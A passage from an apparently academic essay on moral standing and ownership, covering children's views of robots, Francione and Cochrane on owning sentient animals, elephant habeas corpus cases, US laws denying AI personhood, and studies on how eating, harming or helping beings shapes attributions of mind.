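Kahn and colleagues' other reply relies on Severson's 2010 study of a robot dinosaur called Pleo. When children said that Pleo had an ability, such as being able to feel, Severson asked whether they had to pretend that this was so. According to Kahn and colleagues, the answers showed pretence about a stuffed animal but not about Pleo. Shen instead reports that, to Severson's surprise, the amount of pretence did not differ significantly between Pleo, the stuffed animal and the other things the children discussed. The children credited the stuffed animal with very little, so they had little to pretend about. Both accounts agree that the children mostly meant what they said about Pleo. But if Shen is right, the question did not reveal pretence even where one would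 most expect it, so the children's answers are only weak evidence that they weren't pretending about Pleo.

### A talking face without a body

Reinecke and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their robot had a humanlike body. Shen's comparison suggests that a body makes a difference. When Momo was just a face on a phone, only 47 per cent of the younger children and 17 per cent of the older ones passed the strict test for hitting it, compared with 93 and 43 per cent when Momo was a robot. The face used the same software and gave the same replies, but it could not shake hands or dance, so the robot may have seemed to have more of a mind as well as a body to hurt.

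Young children can object to mistreating something that exists only on a screen. In a 2008 study by Nathan Freier that Shen describes, a researcher called a humanlike virtual character stupid for a poor move at noughts and crosses, and the character protested that this hurt its feelings. Ninety per cent of the 8- and 9-year-olds said the insult would be wrong even in a place where people behaved that way. Freier did not require them to give a moral reason, though. Before Shen took children's reasons into account, all the younger children in Shen's study also said it was not all right to hit the Momo on the stand. An insult may also be a better test than a blow for a being with no body, because a child can doubt that hitting a face on a screen with a book hurts it and still think that an unkind word might.

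## Can a being be protected from harm and still be owned?

All the children who met the robot Momo thought it wrong to hit a pet, but hardly any objected to owning and selling one. The philosopher Gary Francione rejects this combination of views, arguing that nobody should own a being that can feel. Another philosopher, Alasdair Cochrane, defends it. He argues that animals that can feel have a claim not to suffer, but that most have no claim to be free, because that requires autonomy, which they lack.

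### Why Francione thinks feeling is enough

Nearly everyone condemns "unnecessary" animal suffering. Francione (1996), in *Animals as Property*, objects that when lawmakers and judges decide what is necessary, they take eating cattle for granted and ask only whether a particular treatment serves that purpose. Castration hurts a calf, but it counts as necessary if farmers think it makes the animal fitter for eating. Almost every American anti-cruelty statute also exempts food production, experiments, hunting and trapping. Where a statute has no such exemption, prosecutors often have to prove malice, which is nearly impossible if the owner was following accepted practice.

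Francione concludes that the law only appears to weigh an animal's interests against its owner's, because the owner has rights, including the right to property, while the law treats the animal as a means to the owner's ends. In a later essay for The Philosopher, he argues that even rules that seem kind tend to serve owners. For example, slaughterhouses commonly have to stun large animals before hanging them up, but this also saves money, because a conscious animal thrashing on a chain injures workers and damages its own carcass.

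One of his sources supports him less than he suggests. He quotes an English judge who said in *Ford v Wiley* (1889) that a procedure may be "necessary" if an animal would be unfit for its ordinary use without it. But the judges in that case held that sawing the horns off grown cattle was cruel, even though the farmer stood to profit from it.

So far, this argument is about what happens to property. Francione needs another argument to show which beings should not be property, and in *Animals--Property or Persons?* (2004) he answers that no sentient animal should be, whatever its other mental abilities. The essay in The Philosopher supports this with two imaginary people. Mary is a brilliant mathematician. Fred has late-stage dementia and cannot think beyond the next second, but he enjoys every second he has. A university should hire Mary rather than Fred to teach mathematics, but nobody may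 use either of them for a lethal experiment or as an organ donor. If Fred needed some sense of his own future to have this protection, Francione asks, how much would be enough? Ten seconds, an hour and a day all seem arbitrary. He therefore holds that a sentient being has an interest in reaching its next moment of consciousness. Being a subject-of-a-life, in Regan's sense, requires much more than sentience.

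The example is a persuasive case against killing Fred, but a weaker one against controlling him. A guardian may already decide where Fred lives and what he eats, and may do it well. Francione would reply that a guardian has to act in Fred's interests, whereas an owner may treat property as a resource. That reply depends on his earlier claim that an owner's interests always override those of the being they own when the two conflict. If a legal system can make owners yield in such conflicts, Fred's case shows that sentient beings should not be killed for their organs, but not that owning them is always unjust.

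Francione concludes that people should become vegan and stop breeding domesticated animals. In his view, the parrot's keeper could go on looking after her bird, but nobody should breed another for sale.

### Cochrane's reply about property

Cochrane (2009), in *Ownership and justice for animals*, denies that an owner's interests must always prevail over those of the animal. He relies on the view that ownership is a bundle of separate parts, of which the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré lists eleven. Legislators can therefore remove some of an animal owner's powers and leave the rest of the bundle intact.

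Cochrane takes his examples from British farming. The United Kingdom has banned veal crates, narrow stalls for sows, and the production of foie gras, for which farmers force-feed geese until their livers swell. Producing foie gras would create jobs and please diners, but the geese's interest in not having a pole pushed down their throats outweighs those benefits. Cochrane also points out that corporations have legal rights even though shareholders own them, which counters the claim that the law recognises only persons, who have rights, and things, which have none.

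Francione anticipated part of this in *Animals as Property*, where he distinguishes regulations, such as a rule requiring larger laboratory cages, from prohibitions. A prohibition can recognise an interest that no human benefit outweighs, and he sees this as beginning to repudiate animals' status as property. He and Cochrane could therefore both welcome the foie gras ban. Francione would say that it makes the goose less fully property, while Cochrane would say that the farmer still owns the goose but may do less with it.

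The bans refute the claim that an owned animal's interests are always overridden, but not the claim that they usually are. Cochrane himself says that farmers everywhere are still allowed to confine animals in ways that make them suffer, and to kill male chicks that have no market value. His argument shows that property law leaves room for better protection. Whether legislators will provide it while owners profit from the animals is a political question, and Francione has the stronger evidence on it.

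### Is freedom good for an animal?

Ownership might wrong an animal by making it unfree, even if nobody hurts it. In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Cochrane (2009) considers this objection by asking why freedom is good for people. It cannot be only because freedom is pleasant. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman has good friends and a loving wife, but they are actors and his life is a television programme. Most viewers think he should learn the truth even if it makes him less happy. Nor can it be only because freedom helps people get what they want. A woman brought up in slavery might want nothing more than to serve her master, but most people would still think freedom was in her interest.

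Cochrane's explanation is that Truman and the enslaved woman are autonomous. They can form an idea of a good life, revise it and pursue it, but someone else has taken control of that process. Freedom therefore has intrinsic value for them, meaning it is good in itself as well as for what it brings.

Cochrane thinks most animals can have desires and act on them but cannot step back and ask whether those desires are worth having. He accepts that many animals have what Regan calls "preference autonomy", the ability to act on one's preferences. But a well-treated dog can pursue food, exercise and company even though it is owned, whereas an enslaved woman cannot plan her own life. Freedom therefore has only instrumental value for most animals. It matters when losing it causes suffering or keeps them from some other good, as it does for elephants and polar bears in small enclosures.

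Great apes, whales and dolphins may be exceptions. Some anecdotes describe gorillas expressing regret, which would suggest that they can judge their own past actions, but some experiments suggest that apes cannot restrain their immediate desires. Cochrane says he does not know whether these animals are autonomous, and recommends as a precaution that governments ban keeping and using them.

For other animals, he examines the three powers of an owner that people would most resent if someone held them over a human adult.

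| Owner's power | Need not wrong the animal | Wrongs the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping it | a well-kept pet cat | a fox trapped in the wild |
| Using it | cows and hens that give milk and eggs without suffering or slaughter | painful experiments, killing for meat |
| Transferring it | a sale that causes no distress | taking an infant from its mother too early |

Cochrane tries to show only that owning animals is compatible with treating them justly, not that anyone is entitled to own them. His standard would end most present-day farming. A dairy that met it would have to keep every male calf and every cow too old to give milk. In his essay in The Philosopher, Francione argues that food produced with little or no suffering would be far too expensive, and that anyone who cared enough to pay for it would probably not be eating animal products anyway. The two men are therefore closer on what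 should happen to most farm animals than on whether people may keep pets.

Cochrane's criterion resembles the one Starmans and Friedman found in ordinary people, but their participants used it to judge whether someone owned a being, whereas Cochrane is arguing about whether owning one would be acceptable.

### Babies, dogs and benevolent masters

One objection to Cochrane is that if a lack of autonomy makes it harmless to keep and use an animal, the same should hold for babies and people with severe mental disabilities. Cochrane accepts that neither group has an intrinsic interest in liberty. He replies that they still have interests in staying alive and not suffering, that adults restrict them all the time for their own good, and that nobody may ordinarily use them against the wishes of their parents or guardians. In his paper on ownership, he says that parents hold one of an owner's powers,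 physical control, over their children, and he compares the transfer of an animal with adoption.

These replies rule out child slavery, but not everything that people find objectionable. Suppose a mother sells her newborn to a kind couple who will give it an excellent life. The baby need not suffer, and adoption without payment would have the same result. The baby will later be autonomous and may resent having been sold, but this objection doesn't cover a person whose lifelong disability prevents autonomy. Cochrane could still condemn the sale because of what such a market would lead to, but that reason would not rest on the individual's own interest in not being property.

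Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, grants for the sake of argument that freedom is only instrumentally valuable to animals, but denies that this makes it unimportant. Cochrane's view suggests that an owner could provide the benefits of freedom directly, without giving the animal freedom. Schmidt answers that owners often don't know what would benefit an animal, because it cannot say what it wants, its wants change as it grows, and two cats may want different things. Giving an animal more options is often the best a human can do.

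Control over its surroundings also seems to matter to an animal. In a 1967 experiment that Schmidt describes, Martin Seligman and Steve Maier gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one group could end them by pressing a panel. The dogs that had control recovered quickly. The others later showed signs of "learned helplessness", even in different situations. The experiment involved severe stress, so it is weak evidence about a contented house cat, but it shows that control can affect an animal beyond the pain itself.

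Schmidt's example of a good arrangement is Tommy, a dog on a street in Santiago, Chile. A family fed him, but he came and went as he pleased, barked at cars and visited the neighbours. Schmidt does not think that valuing this freedom requires people to stop keeping animals, though it would count against circuses, greyhound racing and keeping horses in stables. His objection therefore affects what a just owner must provide more than whether an owner can be just.

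*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* rejects Cochrane's starting point, arguing that agency, rather than autonomy, is enough for an interest in liberty, and that this interest deserves the protection of a right. It appeals partly to the republican idea of liberty, which holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will. A kind master still dominates a slave because he could become cruel tomorrow. By the same reasoning, a parrot is unfree while its keeper could sell it, even if she never would. Schmidt doubts that animals have reason to care about a power that nobody exercises. But the power still puts the parrot at risk, because its next owner may be less kind.

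*Liberty and valuing sentient life* tries to derive an intrinsic interest in liberty from widespread public concern about animal pain. That concern is an awkward basis, because many people who worry about animals' pain also keep pets and see no harm in it.

### What the law takes away from owners

Legislators have mostly done what Cochrane describes, though less generously than he would like. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022), then New York's chief judge, surveyed that state's laws. They forbid torturing, neglecting or abandoning an animal, or harming or killing it unjustifiably. Vets must report suspected cruelty. People may set up a trust for a pet's care, and a court dividing property in a divorce may consider a companion animal's best interests. The owner can still sell the animal, and the word "unjustifiably" leaves room for the customs that Francione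 complains about.

The Animal Welfare Act, in force in England and Wales since 2007, prohibits cruelty and also imposes a duty of care on owners. As Cochrane explains, an owner has to provide suitable housing and food, protection from pain and the chance to behave normally. An owner can break this duty through laziness, without intending cruelty.

Some countries recognise animal sentience in their civil codes, but in France this did not remove animals from property law. Since 2015, Article 515-14 of the French Civil Code has described animals as living beings endowed with sentience. The next sentence of the article places them under the rules for property, subject to the laws that protect them.

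Spain went further in a law of December 2021. Article 333 bis of its Civil Code applies property rules to animals only to the extent that those rules are compatible with the animals' nature and with the laws that protect them. Owners must respect the animal as a sentient being when they exercise their rights. When a couple divorces, the judge decides who will care for a pet by considering the family's interests and the animal's welfare, regardless of which spouse owns it. A pet can therefore live with one spouse while the other still owns it.

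The United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 places duties on government rather than on owners. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings, and a minister must respond to each report in Parliament within three months. The act covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs, lobsters and similar crustaceans. In 2009, by contrast, Cochrane had classed molluscs and crustaceans among the animals that probably have no conscious experience. The act does not change who may own a lobster or how a cook may treat one.

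### An elephant asks for release

Lawyers for elephants have sought a right to liberty, which anti-cruelty law does not offer. In 2018, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, petitioned for habeas corpus on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for decades. Habeas corpus is a procedure in which a court makes a captor justify holding someone. The group argued that Happy was so autonomous and cognitively complex that the law should recognise her as a person with a right to liberty, and it asked the court to send her to a sanctuary. It did not claim that the zoo was cruel or was breaking any welfare law.

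Elephant experts supported the petition with sworn statements that elephants are self-aware, have long-term memory, communicate intentionally, solve problems, and feel empathy and strong emotions. According to DiFiore, hardly anyone disputed this. But the statements described elephants in general, not Happy's own condition, and the court decided the case without a trial. The experts also called elephants "autonomous" because an internal cognitive process, not just reflex, directs their behaviour. That is a much weaker claim than Cochrane's definition requires, because an animal could meet the experts' standard without ever having considered what sort of life it wanted.

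The New York Court of Appeals rejected the petition by five votes to two, E&E News reported in *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights*. Writing for the majority, DiFiore accepted that elephants are intelligent and sentient but held that these capacities could not decide the case, since habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans" with certain rights to liberty. Better evidence about elephants' minds would therefore not have changed the result.

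DiFiore also argued that legal persons can usually bear duties as well as rights, and that animals cannot. Babies cannot either, but she compared species, saying that humans have this capacity and that animals lack it both individually and collectively. She added that the group wanted Happy moved from one lawful confinement to another, whereas habeas corpus generally leads to immediate release. She feared that if an elephant could challenge her confinement, pigs, cows and dogs might too, which would threaten farming, medical research and the basis of pet ownership. She thought any such change was for the legislature to make.

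Judge Rowan Wilson dissented because he thought DiFiore was asking the wrong question, since nobody believed that Happy was human. Courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law treated them as property, so having an owner could not by itself prevent a being from using it. He would have let a court weigh Happy's interest in liberty against the zoo's interest in keeping her. The majority called the comparison with slavery "odious" and complained that neither dissenter offered a workable standard. According to the majority, Judge Jenny Rivera's dissent based the right to liberty on autonomy without defining the term.

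The demand for a standard is reasonable, but drawing the line at species avoids the difficulty only by making the capacities irrelevant. Wilson's historical point also matters beyond this case. If Happy had won, she would have gone to a sanctuary that decided where she lived, and she could still have been someone's legal property. A right to challenge confinement gives a being more than protection from cruelty but less than freedom from ownership.

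The same group petitioned on behalf of five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado, again relying on experts who described elephants as autonomous. In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it, holding that the state's habeas corpus statute allows only a "person" to petition and that an elephant is not one, however impressive it may be. As in New York, the group lost even though no one had shown that elephants lack the capacities it claimed they have.

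### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems in advance. An Idaho law of 2022 denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, features of the environment and inanimate objects. A Utah law of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise the legal personhood of AI, animals, plants, land, bodies of water and several other things. Neither law depends on what an AI system can do or feel. The laws don't remove protection from harm either, since both cover animals and both states still punish cruelty to them.

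Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law. It would also deny them personhood, bar them from marrying, managing companies and owning property, and hold people responsible for harm their systems cause.

Denying personhood to a thing does not by itself give it an owner. Utah law, for example, denies personhood to the air, which nobody owns. Personhood does not always prevent ownership either, as Cochrane's example of corporations shows. Developers' control over AI systems comes mainly from existing law on copyright, contracts and computer equipment, which these measures leave in place. But the Ohio bill would block one possible challenge to that control. If people see an autonomous being as its own owner, as Starmans suggests, an AI system might one day seem to have a claim to itself. Under the bill, the system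 could not make that claim in an Ohio court because it could not hold property of any kind.

Ohio's bill would also separate AI from animals by declaring AI systems nonsentient. Under French law, a dog is a sentient being that someone may own, and its sentience gives legislators a reason to limit what the owner may do. The bill would leave AI systems with owners but rule out that reason, whatever researchers later discovered. Francione and Cochrane both treat sentience as a fact about the being, so neither would accept that a legislature could decide it by vote.

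## What besides mental capacities moves these judgements?

A legislature that declares AI systems nonsentient lets a practical decision settle a question about minds, and people may do something similar when they eat animals. Jack and Robbins's experiments suggested that concern for a being can come before judgements about what it can feel. How people use a being, and what they see others do to it, can change how much of a mind they attribute to it. Its species and how dangerous it seems can also affect how far people protect it, even when mental capacities are the same.

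### Denying minds to the animals people eat

Many people enjoy meat and dislike hurting animals. Psychologists call this conflict the meat paradox, and one way to escape it is to believe that a cow cannot suffer much. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked them about animals in general and about a cow. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show animals moral concern and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also lowered their ratings of the mental states a cow needs in order to suffer, but only indirectly.

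Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, showed 66 meat-eating Australian students a picture of a cow and a picture of a sheep, each standing in grass. In the captions, they told the students that the first animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time grazing, and that the second would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets as meat. The students rated how far each animal had 15 mental capacities, from 1 (definitely does not possess) to 7 (definitely does possess). The average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the animal destined for slaughter.

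These averages don't show which capacities the students denied, because the researchers combined them all into one score, including pain, fear and joy, but also desires, planning, goals, seeing and hearing. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, measured perceived capacity to suffer separately. They told people about an animal in a distant country and varied whether it counted as food, whether it was killed, and whether humans were responsible for its death. Only counting as food reduced the animal's perceived capacity to suffer, and this in turn reduced moral concern for it.

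Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the experiment with the two captions on 959 American meat eaters. The average rating fell from 4.81 for the grazing animal to 4.66 for the animal destined for slaughter. They report this as a *d* of 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original. Both figures divide the drop by how much the drop varied from person to person. Dividing it instead by how much people's ratings varied, as in the figures for Corion, gives about 0.15 for the replication and 0.26 for the original.

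In both experiments, people always rated the animal destined for slaughter second, so they might have given lower ratings just because of the order. Two other results make this unlikely. Bastian and colleagues tested 57 vegetarians, whose ratings hardly changed (5.06 and 5.07). In another experiment, with 120 students, ratings fell only among those who expected to eat meat.

That experiment began with the students rating a cow or a sheep. About 20 minutes later, they wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. All of them had agreed to eat meat if asked. Before writing, half learned that they would sample the meat they were writing about, and half that they would sample apples. They wrote with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat in front of them. While the experimenters fetched plates, the students rated the animal that the meat came from. Ratings barely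 changed among those expecting apples (4.40 to 4.38) but fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat.

Bastian and colleagues conclude that people deny minds to animals to avoid discomfort over what they are about to do. The evidence about discomfort itself is weaker. Students whose ratings fell further reported slightly less negative emotion, but the correlation was only −0.19, and those expecting meat felt no worse overall than those expecting apples. Bratanova and colleagues found that people also deny that an animal in a distant country can suffer, which is hard to explain if they only do so to protect their own next meal. The word "food" may be enough to prompt a habitual way of thinking. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the roast meat, so the best evidence about motives still comes from 120 students.

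### When harm or help adds a mind

Cruelty can have the opposite effect. Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner reported in 2013 that people attributed more of a mind to a robot, a patient in a persistent vegetative state and a dead person after reading that somebody had deliberately harmed them. According to *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024), the harm made each victim seem more capable of feeling pain, which led people to attribute other capacities too. Accidental harm did not have the same effect.

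Researchers explain this "harm-made mind" with the theory that people understand any moral act as involving two parties, one who acts and one who suffers or benefits. When people see an obvious wrongdoer but no obvious victim, they imagine that whatever the wrongdoer harmed can suffer.

Wieringa and colleagues repeated the robot experiment with 429 people, and then with 677 people and a slightly different story. Dr Richardson, who looked after a robot called George, regularly oiled its circuits in one version and regularly stabbed its sensors with a scalpel in the other. Half of the readers learned that George could detect and show emotions, and the other half that it had no emotional abilities.

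Readers were more willing to believe that George could feel pain when Dr Richardson stabbed it, but the effect was small. The harm accounted for about 1 per cent of the variance in the first experiment and 2 per cent in the second, compared with 8 and 14 per cent for George's emotional abilities. On average, readers in every group disagreed that George could feel pain.

Readers still thought it was wrong for Dr Richardson to stab the robot, George, but describing George as able to show emotions had no significant effect on how wrong they judged it. In both experiments, readers given that description rated the harm in particular as worse, and although the difference fell just short of significance each time, two such results are harder to dismiss than one. Readers also thought Dr Richardson was less kind and helpful in general if he stabbed the robot, so part of their objection may have been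 to his character.

Harm had no significant overall effect on how much of a mind readers attributed to George. Wieringa and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. They estimate that harm made George seem able to feel pain, which raised the ratings by 0.13 and 0.20 of a point in the two experiments, and that it lowered them by 0.18 and 0.21 in some other way. Readers may have played down George's mind to justify the harm, as meat eaters seem to do with cows. Or they may have sympathised at first and then reminded themselves that George was a machine.

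The negative effect may not be real, though. People who attribute more pain to a robot usually attribute more of everything else too, so the statistical model predicts a higher overall rating when the pain rating rises. If harm made George seem more able to feel pain and changed nothing else, the overall rating would not rise, and the model would include a negative effect to offset the predicted increase. The results can therefore be explained without the title's claim that people "dehumanized" George.

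Helping a robot can also make it seem to have more of a mind. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's household robot had broken down, and that either they or the relative then repaired it or just moved it to the next room. Participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than those who imagined moving it. The repair made no difference when the relative did it.

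Participants who imagined repairing the robot gave it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away, though no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Tanibe and colleagues found that the increase in perceived pleasure could account statistically for both changes. But people also grow attached to a bicycle they have repaired and dislike throwing it away, without supposing that it enjoyed the repair. The effect on the robot's perceived capacity for feeling in general was weaker than the effect on perceived pleasure and was not statistically significant.

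### Why eating and stabbing have different effects

The table puts the results for food animals and for George side by side. All the ratings are on seven-point scales.

| Treatment | Capacity rated | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter for meat, original study | mind overall | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Slaughter for meat, replication | mind overall | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Participant expects to eat the meat, not apples | mind overall | 4.38 | 4.03 |
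| Stabbing a robot that shows emotions, experiment 1 | pain | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| Stabbing a robot that shows emotions, experiment 2 | pain | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| Stabbing a robot without emotions, experiment 1 | pain | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Stabbing a robot without emotions, experiment 2 | pain | 1.34 | 1.57 |

The most plausible reason for the difference is that participants stood to lose something in only one case. A meat eater who admits that the cow suffers has to feel guilty or change her diet, but a reader loses nothing by condemning Dr Richardson. None of these experiments tested this explanation. A future experiment could offer some participants money to damage a robot while others watch. If the explanation is right, those who take the money should attribute less pain to the robot than those who only watch.

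Treatment changes these ratings by less than two-thirds of a point. In the Portuguese survey of animal photographs, ratings of the capacity to feel differed by more than twice that much between mammals and fish. A person's wish to eat beef may therefore shift her view of cows a little, but it probably isn't the main reason people attribute more feeling to cows than to fish.

These studies concern how people use a being, not whether anyone owns it. A farmer who sells sheep for meat and a person who keeps a pet parrot both own animals, but pet owners tend to attribute more of a mind to animals than other people do. If owning an animal affects how people see its mind, the effect probably depends on why they own it. Slaveholders who called people unfit for freedom may have had a motive similar to that of meat eaters.

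### Species, with capacities held equal

A person can also judge two beings to have similar minds and still protect one more than the other. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a view he summed up as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", on which it is right to kill one animal to save several, but wrong to do the same with humans. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) review experiments on whether most people think this way.

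In one experiment, 918 people read that a virus would kill 100 individuals unless scientists developed a vaccine. Developing it would mean infecting and killing 10 healthy individuals of the same species. Participants rated doing so from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). The average was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. Sixty-five per cent said that killing 10 humans to save other humans could never be right, however many it saved. For the animals, the figure ranged from 25 per cent for pigs to 39 per cent for squirrels. Another experiment, with 603 people, included objects. Destroying 10 paintings or chairs to save 100 others scored 5.83, compared with 4.70 for dogs and pigs and 3.28 for humans. People seem reluctant to sacrifice anything, but they are much less reluctant to sacrifice animals than humans, and less reluctant still to sacrifice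 objects.

Humans and pigs differ in intelligence as well as species, so Kahane and Caviola describe two experiments that separate the effects of the two. In the first, 103 people answered questions about either chimpanzees or humans described as so severely impaired that their cognitive capacities were below those of chimpanzees. Participants accepted that the chimpanzees had the greater capacities but thought it more wrong to sacrifice the humans, whose average rating was 3.64. The size of the gap is uncertain because the published average for the chimpanzees, 6.72, and its standard deviation, 1.68, cannot both be right. On a scale that ends at 7, an average of 6.72 allows a standard deviation of at most about 1.3.

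The other experiment reversed the usual difference between humans and animals in the capacity for feeling. Of 203 participants, some judged the sacrifice of puppies with an extremely high capacity for pleasure and pain, and others judged the sacrifice of patients in a persistent vegetative state who had permanently lost that capacity. Participants agreed that the puppies could suffer more, but rated killing the patients as more wrong (3.10 against 3.80, a *d* of about 0.4). If only the capacity for feeling mattered, they would have rated killing the puppies as more wrong.

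Kahane and Caviola conclude that people value humans partly just for being human, although they can't rule out other explanations. Participants may have considered that a patient in a vegetative state was once a person with plans and usually has a family who would grieve. Some may also have doubted that doctors can be certain a patient will never recover. Comparing the patient with stray puppies would not remove the difference, because the patient's past would still count. A better comparison might use a human who had never been conscious and had no living relatives, though people would find that harder to imagine.

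Mental capacities still had some effect. Participants objected more to sacrificing an animal the more intelligent or sensitive they believed it to be. Species had an additional effect, as it did in the ownership experiments.

Children give species less weight than adults do. In a study that Kahane and Caviola describe, 249 children aged 6 to 10 and 224 adults chose between saving one human and saving some animals. Sixty-one per cent of adults saved one human rather than 100 dogs, while 71 per cent of children saved the dogs. When there was only one dog, 35 per cent of children saved it over the human. Fewer children saved pigs, with 53 per cent saving 100 pigs and 18 per cent saving one. Yet the children rated the intelligence and feelings of humans and animals much as the adults did. As children grow up, they therefore seem to give more weight to being human, rather than change their beliefs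 about animals' minds.

Eating meat may influence these judgements. Kahane and Caviola cite a finding that meat eaters who read ethical arguments for vegetarianism endorsed favouring humans over animals more strongly than those who read health arguments for it. They suggest that older children who notice the conflict between caring about animals and eating them may resolve it by deciding that animals matter less. A child could decide this and still believe that pigs feel pain.

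### Dangerous beings

People also seem to care whether a being is likely to hurt them. Drawing on four studies of attitudes to animals, Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin argued in 2014 that people give less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, whatever they think of the animals' intelligence or capacity to feel. The disposition mattered more than the ability to act on it, and people were mainly concerned about human welfare.

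Harmfulness is partly a matter of mind, because a harmful disposition often includes wanting to do harm. But two beings who are equally able to act on purpose can want to do different things. This difference may explain why murderers rank so low in moral standing. Their capacities cannot explain it, because a murderer can feel, plan and choose as well as his neighbour can.

In the experiments on Corion, describing an AI system as autonomous made machines seem both more threatening and more deserving of good treatment, so perceived danger does not always reduce moral concern. However, Corion used its independence to read about the weather. Participants might have been less generous if it had used that independence against its colleagues.

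### What a correlation can show

All this makes it harder to interpret studies that only measure what people believe and how they judge. In the first study by Bastian and colleagues, 63 meat-eating students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies. The more of a mind they attributed to an animal, the more wrong they thought it would be to eat it (a correlation of 0.80) and the less willing they were to eat it (−0.42). Jacobs and colleagues found almost the same correlations, 0.83 and −0.45.

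Beliefs about minds could produce these correlations by making people reluctant to eat clever or sensitive animals. But growing up eating pigs and not dogs might lead people to attribute less of a mind to pigs. Or similarity to humans might raise both ratings, making gorillas seem to have richer minds and to be more wrong to eat. The correlations also depend on which animals are rated. Possidónio and colleagues found no link between how edible an animal seemed and its capacity to think or feel, which Jacobs and colleagues attribute to the large number of mammals and birds on that study's list.

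The correlations are also weaker across people than across animals. Jacobs and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings of the animals that participant saw. People who attributed more of a mind to animals thought it only somewhat more wrong to eat them (a correlation of 0.24) and were hardly less willing to eat them (−0.06).

Experiments that vary a being's capacities are better evidence of cause. When a researcher randomly chooses who reads that Corion is sentient, participants' concern for Corion cannot affect which description they get. The largest effect of sentience on moral treatment in these experiments, a *d* of 0.41, is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. That is much smaller than 0.80, but close to the 0.24 that Jacobs and colleagues found between people. The match may be a coincidence, since the beings and questions were different, but it suggests that the very high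 correlations come largely from averaging over many people and comparing very different beings.

A causal effect in one direction does not rule out an effect in the other direction. A keeper who believes her parrot is afraid may treat it gently, and doing so may then make her see more feeling in it.

### Can relationships give a being moral standing?

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think a being's moral standing should be sought in people's relations with it, not in its inner properties. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, describes the reasoning they share with several others. Most ethical theories decide what people owe a being by first asking whether it is alive, rational or sentient, but nobody can be certain about another being's inner life, and philosophers don't agree on which of these properties matters.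 Coeckelbergh therefore proposes starting from how a being appears to people in their actual dealings with it and in the society around them. For Gunkel, a being's moral status depends on how people treat it.

On this account, a robot could have moral standing because of its place in people's lives, even if nobody found out whether it feels anything. The studies of George and the broken household robot give the account some support as a description, because how people treat a robot influences what they believe about it. But they don't show that treatment *ought* to decide what a being is owed.

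Sætra's most practical objection is that people form relationships on the basis of mistakes. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball, and many children are devoted to a security blanket. If such a relationship is enough for moral standing, the volleyball has it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which relationships count, and the obvious test is whether the other party can feel or respond. That test brings back the inner properties that the relational account was meant to avoid.

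A similar problem arises over which beings gain standing from a relationship. Suppose a woman grows fond of Paro, a robot seal. If her actual relationship with it gives it standing, an identical seal still in its box has none. If a possible relationship is enough, every Paro has standing, but only because of properties they all share. Sætra also points out that these relationships are one-sided, since they depend on how humans see the robot and not on what happens inside it.

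Defenders of the view that standing depends on the relationship itself can reply that traditional theories also rely on appearances, since people judge whether a fish feels pain from what it does. They are right, but a biologist who studies fish can discover that she was wrong about this. On the relational view, it is less clear what the man with the volleyball could be wrong about.

The studies of meat raise a further difficulty for the view that moral standing depends on how people treat a being. On that view, treating a cow as food could reduce what people owe it. People who deny that the cow suffers, because they want to eat it, would then be partly right that it matters less, simply because they eat it. A defender of the view could reply that this relationship is bad and that people should replace it with a better one. But the most obvious reason for calling it bad is that it hurts the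 cow, which depends on what the cow can feel.

Relationships may have a more limited role. Sætra mentions the philosopher Clare Palmer, who argues that actual dealings with a being create responsibilities towards it. Someone who keeps a parrot has to feed it because she has shut it in a cage where it cannot find food. She has no duty to feed wild parrots, although torturing one would be just as wrong as torturing her own.
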